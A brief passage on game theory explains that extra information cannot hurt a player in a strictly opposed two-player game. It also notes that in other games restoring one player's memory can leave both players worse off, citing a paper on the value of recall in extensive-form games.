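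When Eve and Adam have exactly opposite interests, extra information cannot lower the payoff that Eve can guarantee, because she can ignore it. In other games extra information can hurt, and *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* gives a two-player example in which restoring one player's memory leaves both worse off.
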